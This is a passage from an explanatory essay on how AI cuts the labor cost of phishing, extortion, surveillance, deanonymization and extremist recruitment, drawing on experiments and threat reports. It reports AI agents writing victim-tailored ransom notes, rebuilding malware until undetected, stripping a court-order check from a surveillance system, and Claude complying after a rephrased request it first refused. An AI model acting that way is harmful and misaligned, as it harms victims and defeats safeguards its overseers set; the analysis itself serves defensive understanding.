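where p is the chance of a click, q is the chance that a click leads to money, m is the amount taken, w is the value of an hour of the attacker's time, t is the number of hours spent on each email, and k is the bill for AI and web domains. Dividing the result by t gives the profit per hour.

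They set m at $136, an industry estimate. Nobody has good figures for q, so they used the rates at which commercial websites turn visitors into customers: 0.6 percent in real estate, 2.35 percent in the median industry, and 7.9 percent in food and drink. They used either the average US wage of $34.55 or a global average of $2.25 for w. The table uses the global wage and the highest value of q.

| | Human expert | Fully automated AI |
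|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Attacker's time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| AI and domains per email | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Expected take per email | $5.82 | $5.78 |
| Profit per email | $4.69 | $5.70 |
| Profit per hour | $9.40 | $341.90 |

An attacker makes only 1.2 times as much profit from each AI-written email as from a human-written one, but 36 times as much per hour, because AI lets the attacker send 60 emails an hour instead of two.

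The paper's headline figure is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. The paper doesn't show how it calculated this, but the figure most likely comes from the preprint, which used the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. At that wage the human expert makes $6.10 an hour and the AI makes $338.60, or 55 times as much. The later version switched to the global wage but kept the same headline figure. With the new wage, the AI makes 36 times as much as the expert at the highest value of q, but about 80 times as much at the middle value, where the expert makes barely a dollar an hour. At US wages there is no meaningful ratio, because the expert always loses money. The ratio varies this much mostly because it depends on how close the human comes to breaking even.

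The half hour per email doesn't match what the experts did, either. If they spent 30 minutes on the one email that went to 24 people, they spent 75 seconds per person, their profit was about $277 an hour, and the AI's advantage was only 1.2-fold. The researchers point out that one email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied group. Still, writing to a few dozen similar people took little time per person long before LLMs.

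The model also leaves out the time that follow-up takes. At 60 emails an hour and the highest value of q, the attacker gains two or three victims per hour of emailing. If collecting the money took an hour per victim, the 36-fold gain would fall to 11-fold.

A more robust result from the same figures is that AI makes many more people worth attacking. At the lowest value of q, the expected take from an average person is 44 cents. A tailored email costs $1.14 by hand, with a labor share of 99 percent, so an attacker would leave that person alone. With AI, the email costs 9 cents, including a minute of the attacker's time. The attack would remain profitable until the expected take fell to a fifth of the estimate.

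Following up on clicks could still take enough effort to deter attackers. At the lowest value of q, only one click in 167 leads to money. If someone had to spend five minutes on each person who clicked, a $136 theft would take 14 hours of work. A click may also yield nothing if the target signs in with a passkey, because there is no password to steal.

An attacker also needs software. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours to develop, which would cost $16,120 at an engineer's wage. To recover that cost, an attacker would have to email 2,832 people at the highest value of q and 45,860 at the lowest. Someone who downloads a ready-made tool or has an AI model write one could break even after emailing far fewer people.

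*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, an article for general readers, claims that automation reduces the cost of personalized phishing to that of mass email. This is an overstatement, since four cents is 5,000 times what each email earned in the spam campaign that Herley analyzed. AI tailoring makes sense for lists of people whose clicks are worth a dollar or so, a far larger group than executives and the visibly rich.

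### A trial on 7,741 university employees

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test at a German university, TU Braunschweig, as part of its regular phishing training. They started with only email addresses. Web searches found public information on 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. Small open-weight models running on a single graphics processor condensed this information into profiles, picked a plausible sender from a set of invented ones, and wrote the emails. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost 3 cents.

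| Email | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a human expert | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The human expert was a senior researcher who spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. The expert's emails got 2.4 times as many clicks as the AI's, whereas Heiding and colleagues had found a tie. One explanation is that this expert, unlike theirs, tailored every email. Another is that the AI was much weaker. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and dated from 2024 and early 2025, and ChatGPT produced better profiles when the researchers tried it on a few consenting people. Today's open-weight models would probably narrow the gap, though the trial can't show by how much.

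Even the weaker AI was cheaper per click than the human. Seven minutes of work costs 26 cents at the global wage that Heiding and colleagues used, so each click costs the human attacker $1.08 and the AI attacker about 30 cents. At the US wage, the human's clicks cost almost $17 each. An attacker who can move on to new targets would choose the AI. An attacker who needs to get into a particular organization might still prefer the human, because the number of employees to target is limited.

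Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost tripled the click rate, but the comparison is imperfect because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may differ in other ways. For generic emails sent to employees with public information, the subgroup click rates average just under 6 percent. Compared with that average, personalization multiplied clicks by about 1.7.

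On that basis, spending $3 to tailor 100 emails brings in about four extra clicks, at a cost of 72 cents each. In the model by Heiding and colleagues, a click is worth between 82 cents and $10.74, so tailoring would be profitable, but only barely at the lowest value.

The university had told employees that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete suspicious emails, which presumably lowered all the click rates. *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, cites this warning and the simple models as reasons to expect a larger effect elsewhere. The university also exempted the sender from its spam filter, which helped the attacker. This may not have mattered much, because the researchers report that the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails exposed to it.

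People with the most public information were the least likely to click on an AI-tailored email, with a rate of 6.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for those with the least information and 12.1 percent for the middle group. The researchers found that when the models had a lot of material, they wrote vaguer emails, with more paraphrasing and fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be warier. A sparse profile offered little protection. An attacker working by hand might have skipped a technician who appears on one staff page, but the software wrote to everyone it could find. The 3,731 employees with no findable information could receive only generic emails.

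In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested what personal details add by having GPT-4o write emails for 180 US workers. The emails used up to four levels of information: the workplace, then the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project. Each added level raised the odds that someone would say they'd open the link by 28 percent, which roughly doubles the odds from the first level to the last. Wrong or vague details made people more suspicious. The participants knew that every email was fake and had supplied the details themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how people treat real emails. An attacker would often have to guess at the coworker and the project, and a wrong guess could make the email less convincing than leaving the detail out.

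### Older volunteers and phone calls

Reuters journalists and Heiding tested a more vulnerable group. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that 108 older Californians agreed to take part in a study about emails and received one to three AI-written phishing messages each. Twelve of the volunteers (11 percent) clicked, a rate of about 4.5 percent across the 268 emails.

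The nine emails in the test came from five chatbots, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. Emails by Meta's chatbot drew eight clicks, Grok's drew three, Claude's drew one, and ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's drew none. With so few clicks, the differences could easily come from the emails' topics, so they can't be used to rank the chatbots.

The emails were templates with a space for the recipient's name, so this was a test of cheap writing, not of spear-phishing. The researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison, so we can't tell from the 11 percent what AI added. The result does show that a tool anyone can use for almost nothing produces emails that some older people will click on. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

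Phone scams have depended even more on labor, since a caller can talk to only one person at a time. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, surveyed 4,100 US adults, who heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls by AI voices and by people. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports an overall compliance rate of 16.5 percent across five kinds of scam. The rate was highest for calls from a supposed relative in distress, where up to 36 percent said they would or might comply.

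These answers are weaker evidence than clicks. People judging a recording don't believe they're hearing a frightened grandchild, which could make them more skeptical than they'd be on a real call, but saying "I might" is also much easier than sending money. Respondents also couldn't interrupt, ask an awkward question or hang up to call the relative back. The results suggest that AI voices are convincing enough for scam calls, but they don't show that an AI can get someone to pay during a live conversation.

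### What a Russian espionage group automated

The clearest observed case is espionage by a group that Anthropic's September 2026 report calls GTG-20006. The group's activity fits public reporting on the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, including ministries, embassies, defense agencies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

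The group used Claude in all four parts of the work. AI gathered public information and built lists of phishing targets. Automated workflows researched and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. Other AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operator mainly refined the workflows' instructions. Across the hacking operations in its report, Anthropic found that people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

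This case includes the follow-up that the experiments left out. One phishing campaign gave the group access to email records from at least eight organizations, and AI helped it keep that access and extract the data. Espionage is easier to automate from start to finish than fraud because the stolen material doesn't have to be turned into money. The spies want the emails themselves, though a person or a program still has to read them.

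The effort barrier had never protected most of these targets. A Ukrainian ministry was worth an intelligence officer's time long before AI. With AI, one operator could run more at once, and Anthropic judges that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This assessment covers activity on the company's own service and includes no record of the hours the group used to spend. The number of targets is also modest for a system that could have emailed thousands of organizations, perhaps because a state wants to spy on only a limited number of them.

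### Is real phishing becoming more tailored?

If AI has made tailoring easy, a larger share of real phishing should now be tailored. The standard figures don't show whether it is. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, but not how many of them used facts about the recipient. Francia and colleagues point out that other reports count complaints to the FBI or confirmed breaches, and conclude that no one can reliably tell from such sources whether phishing is becoming more or less targeted.

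The security company Barracuda Networks, which Czybik and colleagues cite, found that spear-phishing made up only 0.1 percent of phishing emails but was linked to 66 percent of data breaches. Starting from that share, even a tenfold increase in spear-phishing would raise the total number of phishing emails by less than 1 percent.

Detecting AI authorship wouldn't answer the question either. A spammer can use an LLM to polish one email and send it to a million people, and every copy would count as AI-written though none was tailored. In the Braunschweig trial, GPT-4o's generic email did no better than the human-written one. Researchers would need to compare real emails with what was publicly known about each recipient and track, from before 2023 onward, the share that used such facts. Mail providers hold the emails, but outside researchers would need access to millions of people's private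 mail.

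## Stolen files and anonymous accounts: when everyone is worth investigating

A break-in can give an attacker years of someone's emails and photos, but the attacker may have to search through thousands of harmless ones to find the few that could really hurt that person. Because this search took time, blackmailers looked for victims who obviously had money and something to hide. Secret police had staff to do the reading, but they still had to choose whose mail to open. Most people's secrets were safe partly because searching their files would have taken too long for the little it was likely to reveal.

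In most computer extortion, the attackers don't read the victim's files. Ransomware gangs encrypt the files and demand payment to unlock them, which works on strangers because nearly everyone wants their files back. Many gangs also copy the files, often gigabytes at a time, and threaten to publish them with only a rough idea of what they contain.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that LLMs could make it worthwhile for attackers to read everything they steal. In their simple model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a security flaw and learning to exploit it. That cost is much the same for ten victims as for a million, so attackers target as many people as they can and treat them all alike. But the files themselves are rarely what a person would pay most to protect.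 Someone with good backups can ignore ransomware but might still pay to keep an affair secret.

### Searching the Enron emails

Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. They began with short secrets such as passwords. An ordinary scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and about 30 percent of what it flagged was wrong. An LLM found more than 600, with under 5 percent wrong. Scanning the whole collection cost $1.50 with the tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest LLMs.

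The gap was wider in other languages. The researchers translated 1,000 documents, half of which contained a password. The scanning tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, whereas the LLM did about equally well in every language.

They then sorted the emails by employee, gave each person's mail to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. In one man's mail, it identified his wife from messages about groceries and errands, and a coworker with whom he was having an affair. It had to infer this from hints spread across many emails, which no other model they tried could do reliably. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole collection would cost several thousand dollars.

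If that means $3,000, each mailbox costs $20. A person who spent ten seconds on each of roughly 3,300 emails would need about nine hours per mailbox. That labor would cost $67 at the US minimum wage and $21 at the global wage in Heiding and colleagues' phishing model, so the LLM had little price advantage over a reader paid the global wage. Carlini and colleagues accepted that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected prices to keep falling. GPT-4o mini was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

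If reading a mailbox costs $20 and one mailbox in 150 reveals an affair, a blackmailer spends $3,000 on reading for each affair found. If one victim in five pays, each payment has to be $15,000 just to cover the reading. If reading costs a hundredth as much, $150 is enough.

Finding the affair was a single success, and the researchers don't report how many secrets the model missed or made up. The emails have also been public for more than twenty years, so the model may have been trained on them. But a modern phone holds far more private material than an office mailbox did in 2001. When the researchers ran 540 of one coauthor's photos through two models, they recovered relatives' names, birth dates and addresses, as well as medical information from a scanned invoice.

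Using a model to read through material turns up much less of value when the material doesn't come from someone's private files. Another model helped the team find 12 images containing sensitive financial information among a million random images from the web. At about a cent per image, each find cost more than $800. An attacker still needs to break into a device before this kind of search becomes cheap.

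### Ransom demands written for each victim

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that used an LLM to carry out the attack inside a victim's computer. The model surveyed the files, picked out the sensitive ones, chose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and wrote the ransom note. The researchers tested two open-weight models on a simulated personal computer, a company server and an embedded controller (a small computer that runs equipment), with ten sensitive files planted on each. The larger model found 69 percent of the files and the smaller one 63 percent. Both did best on the personal computer, where the larger model found 83 percent.

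A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. The researchers converted this to about $0.70 at GPT-5's price, though the models they tested can run on an attacker's own hardware without a fee.

The 70 cents covers only part of a crime. The prototype started on a machine that the researchers had already infected, and it didn't try to spread, hide from advanced security software, negotiate or collect a payment. Its ten planted files were also easier to sort through than the files a person accumulates over twenty years. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, the larger model refused to open files that might contain personal information. The attack still encrypted those files, but the ransom note wasn't tailored to the victim.

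Raz and colleagues cite an average ransom of more than $2 million by 2025, and a gang that earns that much has little need to save on reading stolen files. They expect the main effect to be on smaller victims, who used to be unprofitable. That depends on how much work it takes to make a small victim pay, and the prototype didn't include that step.

A criminal did much of this to real organizations in the summer of 2025. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the criminal used Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent, against at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it. Claude analyzed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and wrote ransom notes that cited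 each victim's finances and the regulations a leak would violate.

Claude also drew up "profit plans" listing other ways to make money from the same data. One was to extort individuals who appeared in it, such as a charity's major donors. This is close to what Carlini and colleagues had predicted a few months earlier, but Anthropic describes it only as a plan. The company doesn't say whether any of the 17 organizations paid, and the ransom notes it published are simulations. The case is good evidence that one person with an AI agent could do the work of a criminal team, but it doesn't show whether tailored demands bring in more money than generic ones.

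### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Someone who posts anonymously about an illness or an employer may also mention a city, a degree and a hobby, which together can be enough to identify them. A skilled investigator might need hours to do this, so few anonymous users were worth the effort.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated the search. An LLM condensed an account's posts into a description of the person. An AI agent then searched the web for someone who fit, and either gave a name or declined to guess. The researchers tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, after removing the links, names and other direct identifiers.

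The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly. It correctly named 67 percent of all accounts (its recall), and 90 percent of its guesses were right (its precision). The agent cost $1 to $4 per account, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and they probably reveal more in their posts than people who are. The team also tried the agent on real interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. It appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists (27 percent), but the researchers had no answer key and had to judge the matches themselves.

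In a larger test, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among 89,000 Hacker News users. With the system set so that 99 percent of its guesses would be right, it found 45 percent of the matches. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent, but it was designed to match film ratings and had to be adapted for résumés. The difference is much smaller on film ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents identified 79 percent of people from very sparse ratings, compared with 56 percent for a classical method.

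People who post more are much easier to identify. When Lermen and colleagues linked film fans' activity across different Reddit communities, they identified 3 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In all these matching tests, the person was certain to be somewhere in the pool. A real attacker often can't know that. The researchers account for this with

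precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of accounts that have a match in the pool, T is the share of those that the system matches correctly, M is the share of those that it matches to the wrong person, and F is the share of all other accounts that it matches to somebody anyway. They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, the system could find 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision.

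That is true only if F is at most about one in a million. The researchers tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match, which is too few to tell whether F is one in a million or one in 2,000. If it were one in 2,000, fewer than one guess in fifty would be right. An attacker who searches a huge crowd for a handful of targets could therefore accuse mostly the wrong people.

Newer models can identify anonymous people without a company's cooperation, and in some cases without a web search. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best systems identified the person behind 47 to 48 percent of the interviews, and two of the top five ran on open-weight models. Masking names and other specific terms, a standard way to anonymize text, offered weak protection. In a sample of interviews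 where the systems had identified the person, at least one system could still do so for 85 percent of the interviews after masking.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Iyyer (2026) gave models a single text and no internet access. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. A username leads to everything else the person has posted under it, though it isn't a legal name. This works on people whose writing the model saw in training, so someone who rarely posts is much safer.

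### A private detective for $16

Once an attacker has a name, the rest is ordinary detective work. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from ETH Zurich, the evaluator METR and Cedar Research compared an AI agent with three professional detectives. The detectives, who charged an average of $72 an hour, tried to answer 88 questions about the relationships, homes and histories of seven volunteers. They could use paid databases and AI services, and they got 55 percent right at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent matched that score for $16 and got 78 percent for $70.

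Labor made up nearly all of the detectives' bill, and the agent cut that bill almost 18-fold. If investigation were the attacker's only expense, this would multiply the number of people worth investigating by about 32, using the earlier exponent of 1.2 for the spread of wealth. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the detectives weren't allowed to interview witnesses or visit places, which is much of what people hire them to do.

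The researchers also had the agent compile full dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at roughly $100 each. Of the 89 who reviewed their entire dossier, about 80 percent found at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to find. One dossier reconstructed two overlapping romantic relationships. Another mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution.

Ninety-seven percent of the reviewers also found at least one mistake. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3 percent of the statements were false. In one case, the agent mistook a volunteer's cat, which had its own Facebook page, for the volunteer's sister. Mistakes like this do a blackmailer little harm, since a victim who knows the claim is false won't pay. They are more dangerous when the reader is a police officer who has no way to tell that the claim is false.

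### One operator and an office's worth of dossiers

A state doesn't need to profit from the people it investigates, so the number of analysts it has limits its surveillance. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an operation aligned with the Chinese government in which one operator used Claude in place of a team of analysts. The operator ran what was probably an intelligence desk for religious affairs. Its targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

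Claude read sources in several languages and filled in Chinese-language templates. Each template had spaces for the target's China-related activities, scandals, and *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handles", a Communist Party term for leverage over someone. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings.

Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that a Chinese religious-affairs unit, which once had many teams of analysts, is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. It doesn't explain how it knows the unit's earlier size, and its case study doesn't give the number of dossiers. At 2,000 a month, one full-time operator would have about five minutes for each, so either many of the investigations were very short or nobody checked them carefully.

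Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Chinese security agencies were interested in the religious groups on the desk's list long before LLMs, but they may now be able to investigate less prominent people within them. A cardinal would always have had a file, whereas the desk also profiled private citizens and a college instructor at an institution affiliated with Falun Gong. In a separate case, a user linked to a Chinese police academy used Claude to help produce a report that named ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Claude refused at first but complied when the user rephrased the request.

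These cases can't show how common such surveillance is. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and it published the most notable and novel cases it found. It also can't see what happened to the people in the files. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't appear in a report like Anthropic's, and Klein says some users have moved to such models after Anthropic obstructed them.

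In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can write a dossier on the user of any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the consultant had Claude remove the check for a court order from the part that writes the dossiers. Anthropic banned the account, but this didn't shut the system down because it runs on local models.

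## Radicalization: the recruiter's hours

An extremist recruiter has to win the target over, whereas a blackmailer or an intelligence agency can investigate people without their knowledge. Before LLMs, winning someone over took a human recruiter weeks or months of conversation. Recruiters with limited hours have to guess which of the people they talk to might one day act.

*Tailored Online Interventions* (CTC Sentinel, 2015), by the American extremism researcher J.M. Berger, describes how the Islamic State used those hours. Berger monitored about 1,600 Twitter accounts belonging to the group's English-language supporters and the people they dealt with. Supporters looked for receptive people in Muslim communities online, including mainstream ones, and gave friendly answers to anyone who came to them with questions. They then formed a small community around the target. Recruiters often posted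 50 or 60 times a day, and the most prolific sometimes passed 250, so the target could find company at any hour. They urged the target to distrust outsiders, moved the conversation to private channels, and worked out whether the target might be willing to spread propaganda, move to Islamic State territory or carry out an attack at home.

The Islamic State was already using bots to spread its propaganda in early 2014, and they posted so much that people came across it without looking for it. But Berger argues that propaganda alone is not enough to win over a typical recruit, and people had to hold the conversations that completed the process.

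### Thousands of hours for one young woman

Alex (a pseudonym) was a 23-year-old Sunday-school teacher who lived with her grandparents in rural Washington State. In August 2014 she saw a news alert about the beheading of the journalist James Foley and went on Twitter to find out why anyone would approve of it. Rukmini Callimachi of the New York Times used Alex's messages to reconstruct what happened next, in an article that the Taipei Times (2015) republished.

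By October, a man who said he was an Islamic State fighter was chatting with Alex for hours every day. In November she met Faisal, who became her almost constant companion and taught her about Islam. Callimachi told MPR News (2015) that Alex and her contact talked for up to seven hours a day. She announced her conversion on Twitter in December. When she found a mosque five miles from home, Faisal discouraged her from going. In February he offered to buy tickets to Austria for her and her 11-year-old brother, so that she could meet a future husband. Her grandmother confronted him in March and he promised to stop, but he and Alex were still exchanging messages months later.

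People using several dozen accounts spent thousands of hours on Alex over more than six months. If the total was 2,000 hours, that comes to about 11 hours a day and would cost $14,500 at the US minimum wage. They also sent her money and chocolate, but labor must have made up a very large share of the total cost. She still hadn't left home when the article appeared.

Berger found at least dozens of supporters targeting Americans in this way. If 50 of them each gave five hours a day for six months, they would have about 45,000 hours, enough to court 22 people as intensively as they courted Alex. This is a rough estimate, because one supporter could chat with several targets at once and most targets surely got less attention than she did. It still shows why recruiters had to choose among targets, and there was a good chance they would drop someone who was only mildly curious, or who argued back,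 for a better prospect.

### A patient recruiter for every sympathizer

Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, warned in early 2024 that chatbots could radicalize people. He had talked to a chatbot that posed as an Islamic State leader and tried to recruit him on Character.AI, a service where users create chatbot characters. Researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague have suggested that AI could help recruiters by automating their interactions with targets on social media.

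An AI recruiter could take over most of what Alex's contacts did. It could search posts for signs of loneliness or anger, run all the accounts in the small community, and reply at any hour in the target's language. The experiment with AI partners on WhatsApp suggests it could also keep up a false friendship for at least a week.

AI would save recruiters the most time on the people who never join. Suppose one sympathizer in 200 would ever act, and a recruiter needs 50 hours with each to find out. Each successful recruitment then takes 10,000 hours on average, or about five years of full-time work. If software does the talking, the 199 failures take up little of the recruiter's time.

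However, more conversations don't create more people willing to act. Berger notes that even generous estimates put the Islamic State's online supporters at a fraction of 1 percent of Twitter users, and that most of those who post in support of the group never act. He writes in *How terrorists recruit online and how to stop it* that social media had already made it efficient to sift through the public for "rare individuals". If the number of such people is fixed, reducing the effort of conversation brings only a limited gain. In Herley's model with a fixed pool of viable targets, a tenfold cut in cost multiplied the number of victims by 2.4. The gain would be larger if conversation can make more people receptive. Alex's case suggests that it sometimes can, since she had never heard of the Islamic State before the news alert, though she was also isolated and looking for friends.

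Personal ties are harder to replace. Faisal could offer Alex a marriage, a journey and a place among people who would welcome her. An LLM can promise all of this, but a person still has to meet the recruit at the airport. Berger found that offline recruitment mattered more the closer a target lived to the group's territory. Someone who plans to attack alone at home doesn't need to meet anyone, so this safeguard works better against recruitment into an organization than against incitement to lone violence.

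A group that talks to thousands of strangers also exposes itself to the police. One of the accounts that publicly urged an attack on a 2015 Muhammad drawing contest in Garland, Texas, belonged to an American posing as an Islamic State supporter. Recruiters were suspicious of newcomers who immediately asked to talk in private. Software would have the same difficulty telling a sincere recruit from an informant, and the police can use LLMs to pose as recruits.

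Recruiters' hours may also matter less than they did in 2015. Euronews (2026) reports on a study that found radicalization once took months or years and can now take weeks or days. The researchers attribute this to short propaganda videos, recommendation algorithms and the vulnerabilities of adolescence. Young people and minors accounted for 42 percent of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025, about three times the share in 2021. If videos radicalize young people that quickly, a shortage of patient recruiters wasn't protecting them.

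### People who do it for nothing

Volunteers already do much of this work. *ISIS and the Lonely Young American* (Religion & Politics, 2015) includes an extract from Callimachi's article, which reports that the Islamic State ran a 24-hour online operation and that sympathetic volunteers greatly extended its reach. Berger couldn't establish the ratio of volunteers to formal members. Conversations that went beyond first contact typically included at least one formal member, and often four or five.

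The network called 764 is a more extreme example of unpaid labor. It belongs to The Com, a loose online scene described in Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). Some groups in this scene befriend children, mostly girls, coerce them into self-harm or sexual acts, and use the recordings to force them into worse acts. Members often have no clear ideology. Europol identifies status and recognition from other members as a key motive, alongside an attraction to violence, misogyny and elements of extremist belief. Canada listed 764 as a terrorist organization in December 2025.

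For someone who enjoys tormenting a child, the time spent doing it is part of the reward, so the effort that protects a pensioner from a scammer does little to protect that child. A member of 764 also pays no wages that AI could save. AI could still help members approach more children and find the most vulnerable among them. Some members might not want the help, because they would get less recognition for abuse that a program carried out. Europol doesn't report how many hours members spend, so there is no way to tell how far time limits the number of victims.

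Volunteers get tired and move on, and a small movement may have very few of them. AI would therefore probably be most useful to groups with hardly any members, or with none who speak the target's language.

### What the persuasion experiments measure

No one can ethically test whether a chatbot turns people into terrorists, so the closest large experiments concern ordinary politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. Conversations averaging nine minutes with different versions of GPT-4o moved people's agreement with a statement by 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

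Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a message written by the same model, which fits Berger's view that talking achieves what propaganda can't. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a small open-weight model to be more persuasive. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o, so an extremist group wouldn't need a large company's model to persuade people.

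A recruiter needs action as well as agreement. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the chatbot that changed the most minds weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which is the finding most relevant to recruitment because recruiters look for sympathizers who haven't yet acted. But people who sign a petition on nuclear disarmament risk very little, so the result doesn't show whether AI could persuade them to leave home or kill someone.

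AI also persuades at least as well as skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and earned bonuses for changing minds. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached. An AI posing as a friend would have to send short messages and might lose its advantage, but a recruiter who is short of time only needs it to match a skilled human.

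All these participants had agreed to talk about politics for money. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for their own everyday purposes. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these voters' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations.

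The hidden campaign failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Forty percent of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. A chatbot built to radicalize the general public would face the same difficulty. Sympathizers, however, bring up the subject themselves, as Alex did. The stealth experiment is therefore good evidence against mass radicalization by chatbot, but much weaker evidence about the people a recruiter would choose.

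### Lowering and raising belief in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are closer to extremism, since many extremist movements rely on them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory they had named by about 20 percent on average. The study had 2,190 participants, and the effect was undiminished after two months.

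Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested the opposite direction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, talked to a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
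|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The normal safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference. An instruction to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to mislead and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. A recruiter would choose a different model and leave out the instruction to be accurate.

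The researchers corrected the false claims as soon as each session ended. In the first study, the correction lowered belief to 5.8 points below where it had started. Correcting the claims was ethical, but it means nobody knows how long the raised beliefs would have lasted. In real recruitment, nobody corrects the claims, and the recruiter tells the target not to trust people who might.

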